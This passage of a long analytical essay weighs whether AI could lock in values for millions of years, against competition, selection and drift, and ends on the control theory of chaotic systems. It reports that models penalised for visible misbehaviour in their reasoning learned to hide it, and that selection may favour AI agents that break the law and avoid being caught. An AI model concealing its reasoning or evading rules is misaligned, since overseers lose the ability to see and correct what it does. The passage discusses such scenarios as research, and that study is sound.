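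This reply explains how the institution could keep its goal, but the institution may still become less competent. A restored mind knows nothing that has happened since it was stored, and the more the world has changed, the more it must learn before its judgment is useful. Drift comes from learning, so the institution can reduce it by supervising what its systems learn, or avoid it by stopping the world from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the second option and its main drawback, that a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early could never leave the Earth. Overall, the paper considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to. It finds no convincing objection to total stability, but can't rule out every possible source of change.

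### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters are the easier part of the last step. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years, so the institution would have to be hardier than humanity is now, and it probably would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops. AI systems that ran on nuclear power would not need crops, and no biological disease could infect them.

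Rebels and rivals are a bigger threat, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It would not depend on human soldiers or officials who might change sides, and in the extreme case it could assign an AI to watch each person constantly.

The authors describe this as affordable, but their case relies on cheaper computing and a richer world. They estimate that renting enough computer chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so a hundredfold fall might take 8 to 26 years. They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone,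 since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission. Their main uncertainty is whether hackers could do worldwide damage to such a centralised system.

They also regard this step as solid, assuming the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant civilisation could achieve it. Stability for a trillion years would require space travel and would leave more time for unknown physical events or a meeting with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

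The assumption of dominance is the most doubtful part of this step. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks that technology could remove many of the things that have upset past regimes, including rulers' deaths, the turnover of generations and natural disasters, but he sees no particular reason why it would stop one society from attacking another.

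Karnofsky suggests three ways attacks might end anyway. The first country to automate science might quickly gain a lead over the rest equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. These are reasonable possibilities, but none follows from the invention of AGI alone. Karnofsky was also "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in as a whole.

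### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill adds several ways goals might persist, some of which don't require a machine-run institution. For example, a ruler might become immortal. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Such a government might not be stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a human brain might come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. For example, a Politburo of Stalin copies might not last long, because each would want to be in charge. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than old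 age.

Hanson objects more generally that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any human, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a lifetime. It's also easy to imagine a world where immortals compete and none dominates.

Hanson is right that immortality alone isn't enough, but MacAskill combines it with other technologies. People who could edit their own minds might choose never to change them. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, or someone could adopt a preference for obeying a certain teacher and another for keeping the first. Rulers could also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator would not need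 to spy on a population designed to love him. Even without a dictator, each generation could fix its own moral opinions in the next, which would remove one way moral progress may happen.

Hanson's examples don't count against a mind designed in this way. Firms change their values partly because new people join and rivals put pressure on them. People change partly because evolution gave them values that respond to age, hunger and social approval, and a designer could leave such responses out. We don't yet know whether anyone can build a mind that keeps learning but never changes its values. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values will be separate enough from the rest of it for this.

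A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argued that self-modification would work against stability because it would act like faster evolution, and people who locked in their minds would lose to people who could still adapt. This objection is strong against fixing skills and beliefs but weaker against fixing goals, because an agent can keep the same goal for a million years while changing its methods every day. The goal puts the agent at a disadvantage only while it has rivals, and only if pursuing it diverts resources that a rival would use to compete.

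### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can initially be confident of keeping power for only 10 years. They use those 10 years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea in ageing research that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy each year. The leaders need a plan only for the next period, so someone who thinks superior intelligence helps mainly over short horizons could still accept this argument.

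MacAskill gives the mathematical condition in a footnote to *Better Futures* (2025), the essay series to which *Persistent Path-Dependence* belongs. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time that the regime falls at time t if it has lasted until then. The probability that it survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral of the hazard stays finite as t grows, which requires the hazard to eventually fall faster than 1/t.

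Reaching escape velocity is demanding, because the leaders must make each longer period safer than the shorter one before it. Suppose that the first period lasts 10 years, each period is twice as long as the last, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every period. This is the borderline case, in which the hazard falls like 1/t. The regime has a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, or about 10 million years, whereas a regime with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year has about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting even a thousand years. But its chance of survival still shrinks towards zero over time. If the risk also halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

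MacAskill describes a benign version in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). A country that led in AI might pause development for a month to think, realise that it needed longer, and extend the pause until it had thought enough. A commenter replied that the two stories differ, because the rulers' motives stay constant in the first, while reflection is supposed to change people's motives. But holding motives constant leaves a gap in the story about rulers, since over 10 million years a regime could keep its power and gradually change its aims. Its founders would then have had enormous influence over the future but little control. To have control, they would also need the safeguards against drift.

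### Someday or this century

Even if lock-in is feasible, it might not happen for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it will almost certainly happen eventually if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state and never leaves once it has entered. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind at any time, but may never get another chance if it embraces lock-in for a few years.

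The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks some forms of lock-in are likely, but he is more sceptical that a radical form will arrive soon after AI makes human labour obsolete. If lock-in had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would be 99.995 per cent likely within 10,000 years but only about 10 per cent likely within a century. The argument from a fixed annual chance therefore supports the claim that lock-in will happen eventually much better than the claim that it will happen soon. Barnett is doubtful because civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values. Even if people align the first generation of AI systems, he sees no reason to assume that every later generation will keep the same values.

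MacAskill replies that the annual chance is about to rise sharply. He expects AI to speed up technological progress so much that a small lead could make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. Such rapid change would also frighten those in power into securing their positions, and longer lifespans would give them more to gain from doing so. In his shorter summary, he gave a chance of over 1 in 3 that an explosion in AI capabilities would begin within ten years.

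MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with equal probability. If p is the probability of a good future, the variance is p(1 − p), so a fall of a third takes it from 0.25 to about 0.167, which corresponds to p = 0.79 or p = 0.21. A well-informed observer's estimate would typically have moved from 50 per cent to about 79 or 21 per cent by 2100. That would be a very large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgment and doesn't come from a model. It also measures how predictable the future will become, and the future could become more predictable without anyone controlling it.

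MacAskill's case for lock-in this century is strongest if one power becomes dominant. That may not happen. In one possible outcome described in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first. MacAskill thinks a country without worldwide dominance could still lock in its own constitution. But the lock-in would last only as long as the country kept its share of global power.

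In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggested that global governance might make the whole world system more likely to decay. He later admitted, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

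## The view that competition and drift will decide

The argument for lock-in depends on one power or coalition dominating the world. If many agents keep competing instead, each must do whatever it takes to stay competitive, and intelligence doesn't free an agent from this pressure when its rivals are intelligent too. Assadi argues that the long-run future may then be one that nobody chose. Assadi doesn't predict this outcome, but concludes that ruling it out would be a serious mistake.

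### Farming and other things nobody chose

In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition steers the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. The result doesn't have to be bad, but it must be lastingly and significantly different from anything the dominant actors would have picked beforehand. A compromise that leaves every major power partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the powers chose it. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count either.

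In Assadi's main historical case, early farmers usually won territory from healthier hunter-gatherers because they outnumbered them. Over thousands of years the losers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. A band that disliked farming could refuse to do it, but then it tended to lose its land to a band that didn't refuse. Only an agreement among all bands could have stopped the process, and Stone Age technology made that impossible. (Assadi calls this account of how farming spread a plausible interpretation of the evidence.)

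Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, makes the point more generally. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that states would form, slavery would become common or disease would spread, and nobody chose the move to industrial society. He argues that no generation can choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, so it is unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity "lose control of its future". His example is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people inside a simulation. Those people have much less control over their own lives than hunter-gatherers had, but perhaps not much less over the long-run future.

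A reader offered the counterexample that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, even though southern China has a similar climate and similar crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can last, but he thinks technology matters more over long periods. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stayed the same, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC, though nobody knows how to measure this. The counterexample is also weaker than it looks, because a lasting difference between two cultures shows that someone had influence, but not that anyone got the outcome they wanted.

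Whether a change in values counts as a loss of control depends partly on what caused it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines explaining to Aristotle why slavery is wrong. If Aristotle would have come to agree, then preventing later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson thinks values changed mostly because of competition, accident and economic growth, and that reasoning had little to do with it. Carlsmith points out that if values will keep drifting this way until the future looks worthless to us even after reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to try to control it more.

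### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type that grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, perhaps because it spends slightly less on anything except growth. After t years, the ratio of this type to everyone else is

R(t) = 10⁻⁶ × 1.01ᵗ

The type makes up half the population when R reaches 1, which takes

t = ln(10⁶) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 years

After another 1,390 years, everyone else is down to one in a million.

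Starting out rarer makes little difference. A type that begins as one in a billion needs about 2,080 years. For the same reason, a single intervention doesn't achieve much. A government that destroyed 99.9 per cent of the fast-growing agents would gain about 700 years before it had to do so again.

The number of generations matters more than the number of years. If the advantage is 1 per cent per generation, the type would need about 35,000 years to make up half of a human population with 25-year generations, but less than four years to make up half of a software population that produced a new generation every day.

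This arithmetic assumes that the same trait stays advantageous. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change is one reason selection seems weak today, since few practices stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. If a coin toss decided every 200 years whether the trait helped or hurt by 1 per cent, the ratio would rise and fall, and would typically take nearly 10,000 years to change a millionfold in either direction.

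Wealth also protects people from selection. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they can afford the cost. Assadi thinks both protections may be temporary. Income per person can't grow forever on fixed resources, and once it stops growing, population growth could push it back towards subsistence. If technology also stopped changing, selection would have enough time to take effect.

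### Selection among digital minds

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. They differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of this requires DNA. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of any trait z from one generation to the next:

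Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between an agent and its successors. The first term is selection, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers any change introduced by copying, including goal drift.

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different constraints. Some agents must obey the law, while others must only avoid getting caught breaking it. The second kind has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. This can happen even if nobody wants AI that breaks the law and no agent aims to spread. Hendrycks infers that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others.

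Lewontin's conditions show that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. If the authorities reliably shut down agents that break the law, selection favours obedience. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for this to work: the expected penalty for a misaligned AI must be at least the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to humans. If that share is 10 per cent and a misaligned AI loses half its resources when caught, the authorities must catch at least one in five misaligned AIs.

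Punishment can also select for concealment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. So the authorities can influence which AI systems spread and still not get the kind they intended.

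Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers where selection could lead if it continued for a very long time. In one scenario, digital minds gradually hand over their mental functions to more efficient specialised programs, until a complex and productive economy contains nobody whose life is worth caring about. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes.

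Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that our distant descendants, biological or artificial, will simply know that they want more descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of desires that led to reproduction in the environments where they evolved. In varied and changing environments, he argues, a mind that pursues reproduction directly would work out better ways to achieve it. He thinks a world government wouldn't change this, because selection would then favour agents who were good at winning its support. The only alternative he sees is a strong government that stops evolution almost completely, and he thinks the risk of decay is too great to justify it.

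Hanson may be too quick to dismiss governments that let evolution continue under rules they set. If a government allowed only agents with a certain goal to reproduce, agents would either have the goal or pretend to have it. Which they did would depend on how well the government could inspect their minds.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose their influence long before digital minds evolve into something strange. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this might happen without any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. When they wrote, labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century.

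If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their people. An AI-funded state could also use AI police and soldiers, which would not refuse orders the way humans sometimes do.

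Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having governments tax AI and share out the money, would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would come to depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Meanwhile, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying against restrictions.

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes the economic step. If wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could copy them cheaply, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax any earnings above that. The essay also argues that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies probably wouldn't compete until they had all lost power, because aligned AI could give them honest advice and only a few people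 would need to agree. Its guess is that disempowerment of everyone, despite a technical solution to alignment, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good argument that some humans would keep power, but it relies on property rights, which owners need a state to enforce. It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with a company's managers might do whatever keeps the company ahead, because that is what they approve of. A few dozen powerful people could also still be competing with one another. Having fewer competitors makes coordination easier, but it doesn't give any of them control of the long run.

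*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. It might not continue if AI still needed people. In the population model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a shrinking human population slows the reproduction of AI and leaves it more vulnerable to shocks. AI then does less harm, so humans never die out. That protection would end once AI could maintain itself without people.

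### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

- **A world government** could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but a burst of growth in one country might make conquest possible. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95.
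- **Strong coordination** could let independent powers hold back together, as they did when they limited the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. To do this they have to overcome commitment problems, in which parties would gain from an agreement but can't trust one another to keep it.
- **A strong defensive advantage** could let a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them until ocean navigation improved.

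If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, then its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers. With the invented values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the bound is 0.21. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humans die out or uncontrolled AI takes over first, the bound falls to about 0.17.

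The formula can give a low bound without the highly confident beliefs that Assadi says are needed to dismiss the possibility. Someone who thinks each of the three conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones fail, gets a bound of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. An 80 per cent chance for the last condition may be reasonable, because the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong.

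However, the true probability could be well above the bound, because even if a world government came to power, it might do nothing to restrain competition, or it might not last. Assadi notes that a government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

The bound could also be too high. If all three conditions fail and competition continues indefinitely but doesn't favour any particular goal, the world might still end up reflecting what its inhabitants originally wanted.

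### Copying the winning strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, sets out a premise that would lead to this result. The premise is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a similar one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning power usable for many purposes. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games like noughts and crosses can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use that strategy too.

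People who want to fill the galaxy with art might own 30 per cent of all resources, while agents who only want to copy themselves own the rest. If both groups earn 5 per cent a year and reinvest everything, the art lovers will still own 30 per cent in a million years. They can start making art once competition has ended. In this case, the covariance between an agent's goal and its growth in the Price equation is zero, so selection changes the agents' behaviour but not the mix of goals. Assadi similarly mentions that a group could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe from attack and then turn to what it values.

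The art lovers have to be patient to keep their share. If they spend a fifth of their income on art from the start, they grow at 4 per cent a year, and their share falls to 14 per cent after a century and 0.4 per cent after five.

For some goals, waiting doesn't help. A band that loved foraging could have kept its land by copying the farmers, but it would have had to give up foraging. Anyone who wants to prevent suffering now, or wants humans to keep making the important decisions, faces the same problem. People who want humans to survive also have to protect food and clean air, so they can't copy every strategy open to a machine that needs neither.

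In his post, Christiano granted that a misaligned AI may care more about the long term than people do, but he treated this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage for such an AI could lose much of the universe's potential value. He added that humans are likely to make other mistakes that a misaligned AI would not. For example, they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI that defers to them would have the same problem. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI that would gather useful resources for its owners and leave them in control, even if they couldn't tell which resources would be useful. But he conceded that some people may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

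Most of these problems are specific to humans. A superintelligent agent with a goal about the distant future could be perfectly patient and understand its rivals' strategies, so the assumption is more plausible for a contest among such agents than for one between humans and AI. The agent would still have to guard its goal against drift, and it would fall behind if this took more resources than its rivals used to guard theirs. Even if it succeeded, it would only keep its share. An agent that began with 5 per cent of the world's resources could eventually decide what to do with about 5 per cent, and its rivals would decide the rest.

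### Predictable without being controlled

When the assumption fails, an observer may be able to predict the outcome of competition even though none of the competitors can change it. In the earlier example, anyone who knew about the 1 per cent advantage could predict which type would dominate in 3,000 years. But if the probability of that outcome is 0.99 whether an agent works for it or against it, the agent has no control over it. More intelligence would improve the agent's forecast but not its control, unless it also helped the agent bring about one of Assadi's three conditions. With random drift, nobody can predict the result either.

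Competition sometimes has more than one stable result. Drivers have fewer accidents when they keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, so one side becomes standard, but it could be the left or the right. An agent that acted early could choose the side, and drivers would then keep to it out of self-interest. Hanson allows that the evolution of values may also have many possible equilibria, including some in which the agents that reproduce most also promote something else worth having. But he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long, and adds that the equilibrium itself might drift.

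## Whether control requires prediction

Barak and Edelman's doubts about long plans and the case for machine-run institutions both depend on whether an agent can control something it can't predict. Readers commenting on Heninger and Johnson's essay about chaos made two claims that seem to conflict. One was that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The other was that an agent with even a tiny influence on a chaotic system, and precise enough measurements, could largely control it as far into the future as it liked. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, shows how far each claim is right.

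### How much an agent has to observe

Anyone who balances a broomstick on their palm is controlling a system they can't forecast. A slight lean grows quickly, so nobody can predict which way the stick will be leaning a minute from now. But a person who keeps watching it and moving their hand only needs to predict its motion a fraction of a second ahead.

The simplest model of this kind of task is

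x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

where x(k) is the distance from the target at step k, u(k) is the controller's correction, and a is the factor by which the distance grows if nobody corrects it. Let a be 5, the same rate of growth as in Heninger's pinball example. A controller that could see x exactly would set u to −5x and be on target one step later. Real observations are less detailed, and the question is how much detail the controller needs.

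Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. One step later the interval is 5 wide, and after two steps it is 25 wide. Corrections move the interval but don't shrink it. Observations do shrink it, because R bits of information tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains x. Each step therefore multiplies the width by |a|/2ᴿ, and the uncertainty shrinks only if

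R > log₂|a|

This is the data-rate theorem. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the point where the theories of control and communication converge. For a = 5, the threshold is about 2.3 bits per step. The controller needs slightly more if it must receive one of a fixed set of messages at each step and random disturbances also affect the system. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that six possible messages, or about 2.6 bits, are necessary and sufficient in that case.

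Predicting the same system 12 steps ahead, without intervening, requires an initial measurement 5¹² (about 244 million) times finer than the forecast. That takes about 28 bits, all at the outset. A feedback controller also uses about 28 bits over 12 steps, but it collects them a little at a time with the same crude instrument. To forecast 100 steps, an observer would have to measure the starting state to about one part in 10⁷⁰, which no instrument could approach, while the controller would still need only 2.3 bits per step.

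Disturbances make the difference larger. If something pushes the system by up to B at every step, no measurement at the start can reveal pushes that haven't happened yet, but a controller sees their effects in its next observation. Suppose it knows that x is within C of the target, and it receives one of M messages. It can then correct all but aC/M of the next deviation, and a new push adds up to B. The bound settles where C = aC/M + B, or

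C = B / (1 − a/M)

For a = 5, six messages keep the system within 6B of the target, ten keep it within 2B, and a hundred within about 1.05B. Even with perfect observation, a controller can't do better than B, because it sees each push only after it has happened. So in this model, an agent with perfect observation would do only six times better than a controller with six messages, the fewest that work.

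Real systems can be unstable in many ways at once, and the data-rate thresholds then add up. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits the formula to Nair and Evans. A thousand independent quantities that each grew fivefold per step would require about 2,300 bits per step, which is very little for a computer. The same sum gives the data rate needed to hold a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that stabilising such a system from any starting point is a fundamentally different problem. The simple theorem is therefore a better guide to keeping the world in some condition than to bringing it into that condition.

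### Information and variety

A more general bound applies to any system, linear or not. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure disorder by entropy, the number of bits it takes on average to specify which state a system is in. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes first, and prove that

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

where ΔH is the largest reduction in entropy that the controller can achieve and I is the information it gathers about the system. Each bit of observation removes at most one extra bit of disorder.

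For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of eight states, which is 3 bits of entropy, and the controller can only rearrange the states. If it acts without observing the state, all eight states remain equally likely. If a 2-bit observation narrows the state down to a pair, the controller can send whichever pair it finds to the same two states, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. To guarantee a single final state, it must observe all 3 bits.

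Some blind actions reduce disorder. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a hand brake, which works without any information about the car it is slowing. But when every available action leaves a system chaotic, acting blindly makes the disorder grow. To prevent this, the controller must gather information at least as fast as the chaos creates uncertainty. For errors that grow fivefold per step, that rate is again log₂5, or about 2.3 bits per step.

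A system can be reliably in the wrong state, so low disorder isn't the same as control. The agent also needs enough different actions. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, made this requirement precise with his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose there are D kinds of disturbance, the regulator has R possible responses, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then even the best regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and four responses, at least three outcomes remain possible, even if the regulator always knows which disturbance has occurred.

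Ashby's law requires fewer responses from an agent with a broad goal. If any of three outcomes would satisfy the agent, four responses may be enough to handle twelve disturbances. An agent can also shield what it cares about, as a thick wall shields a room, so that many disturbances have the same effect and don't need separate responses.

### Choosing among the orbits of a chaotic system

Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with very small nudges. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating orbits, all of them unstable. It passes close to each one from time to time, follows it for a while, and then moves away.

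In this method, the controller picks a useful orbit and waits until the system comes near it. Close to the orbit, deviations grow in one direction and shrink in another. The controller slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage, so that on the next pass the system lands where deviations shrink. The system then moves towards the orbit by itself, and the controller repeats the adjustment whenever the system starts to stray. The controller doesn't need the equations of motion, because it can estimate the orbit and the two directions from past measurements.

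Using smaller nudges means waiting longer. In the system Ott and colleagues simulated, their formula implies that making the largest permitted nudge ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Occasional large random disturbances can also knock the system away from its orbit, and then the wait begins again. Later researchers have looked for ways to steer the system to the right neighbourhood instead of waiting, which *The control of chaos* calls the targeting problem.

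Ditto, Rauseo and Spano ran the first laboratory test later in 1990, on a metal ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field. Without a model of the ribbon, they held it in an orbit that repeated every cycle, then in one that repeated every two, and switched between them at will.

This is control as defined earlier, because the motion that occurred depended on which one the experimenters wanted. Ott and colleagues note that small nudges would change regular motion only slightly, whereas in a chaotic system they can select from a large number of orbits. But the controller can select only orbits that the system already has, and would need to change the system itself to create a very different kind of motion.

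### Staying on one wing of the butterfly

The meteorologists Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller could control a system using imperfect forecasts. They used Lorenz's three-equation model, whose path traces two loops like a butterfly's wings and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the system on one wing.

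One simulation represented nature. The controller had no access to its true state, only noisy measurements every 8 time steps, which it used to run three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that stayed on the same wing and used the difference to choose the direction of a series of small pushes. Each setting had 40 runs, each lasting 8,000 steps, or about 107 trips around a wing. A run succeeded only if the system never switched wings.

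| Size of each push | As a share of the typical measurement error | Successful runs out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 |

A push far smaller than the controller's measurement error was enough, but there was a sharp minimum size. Bigger pushes did worse, partly because the controller often acted on false alarms, and an unnecessary push could do harm only if it was large.

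The forecasts in these runs covered about four trips, and the controller held the system for more than 25 times that long. It still needed forecasts, and it rarely succeeded when they covered fewer than about two and a half trips, because the small pushes had too little time to grow before the switch. Control also made the system easier to handle. The state moved only about half as far in each step as it did without control, and Miyoshi and Sun suggest that the pushes had moved it into more stable regions.

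### From three equations to the weather

Miyoshi hopes to apply the idea to storms. Weather forecasters constantly correct their simulations to match the real atmosphere. In *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, he argues that control reverses this process, using small interventions to make the real atmosphere match a chosen simulation. *Taming the Butterfly* (2026), a statement by RIKEN, the Japanese institute where he works, gives the example of a simulation in which a typhoon does no damage.

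*Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) also raises an apparent paradox. A small push makes a large difference only after the time when forecasts fail, so nobody can know which push to make. In response, Miyoshi proposes choosing a target that is less chaotic than the natural weather and staying close to it. The theory still has gaps, and the paper discusses why pushing just one of Lorenz's three variables is enough for control, even though observing only that variable is not enough for forecasting.

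Simulations have become more realistic. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger model. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, used a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour near the sea surface where this would weaken the storm most. The cyclone weakened in all of the six settings they tried except the one that allowed the fewest interventions.

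The areas could be under 1,000 square kilometres at any one time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But the controller had to cut evaporation within them by roughly 25 to 50 per cent, and nobody has a practical way to do this on the open sea at an hour's notice. The controller also had very dense observations and used the same physics model that generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues present the result as a way of searching for interventions and do not claim that cyclones are controllable.

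Attempts to weaken real storms have been less encouraging. In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and winds near its centre seemed to weaken. The American project that followed, Stormfury, ran for about twenty years without confirming a robust effect. A Japanese research programme now aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to search for interventions, because conventional simulations are too slow to test many of them.

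There is also a theoretical obstacle. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers it impossible to steer the entire atmosphere along a chosen path, since this would take large changes almost everywhere. A realistic controller would act on one region, and errors would keep flowing in from outside. He estimates how long it could hold the region as

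T ≈ (1/λ) ln[ (γ + λ) e_in / (b e_out) ]

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, γ is how strongly the controller suppresses them inside, and b is how strongly the outside affects the inside. The terms e_in and e_out are the initial differences from the target inside and outside the region.

Sawada tested this on a simulated chaotic surface. The surface followed the target when enough controllers were spread over all of it. It followed the target only briefly when equally dense and powerful controllers were confined to a region covering 0.4 per cent of the area.

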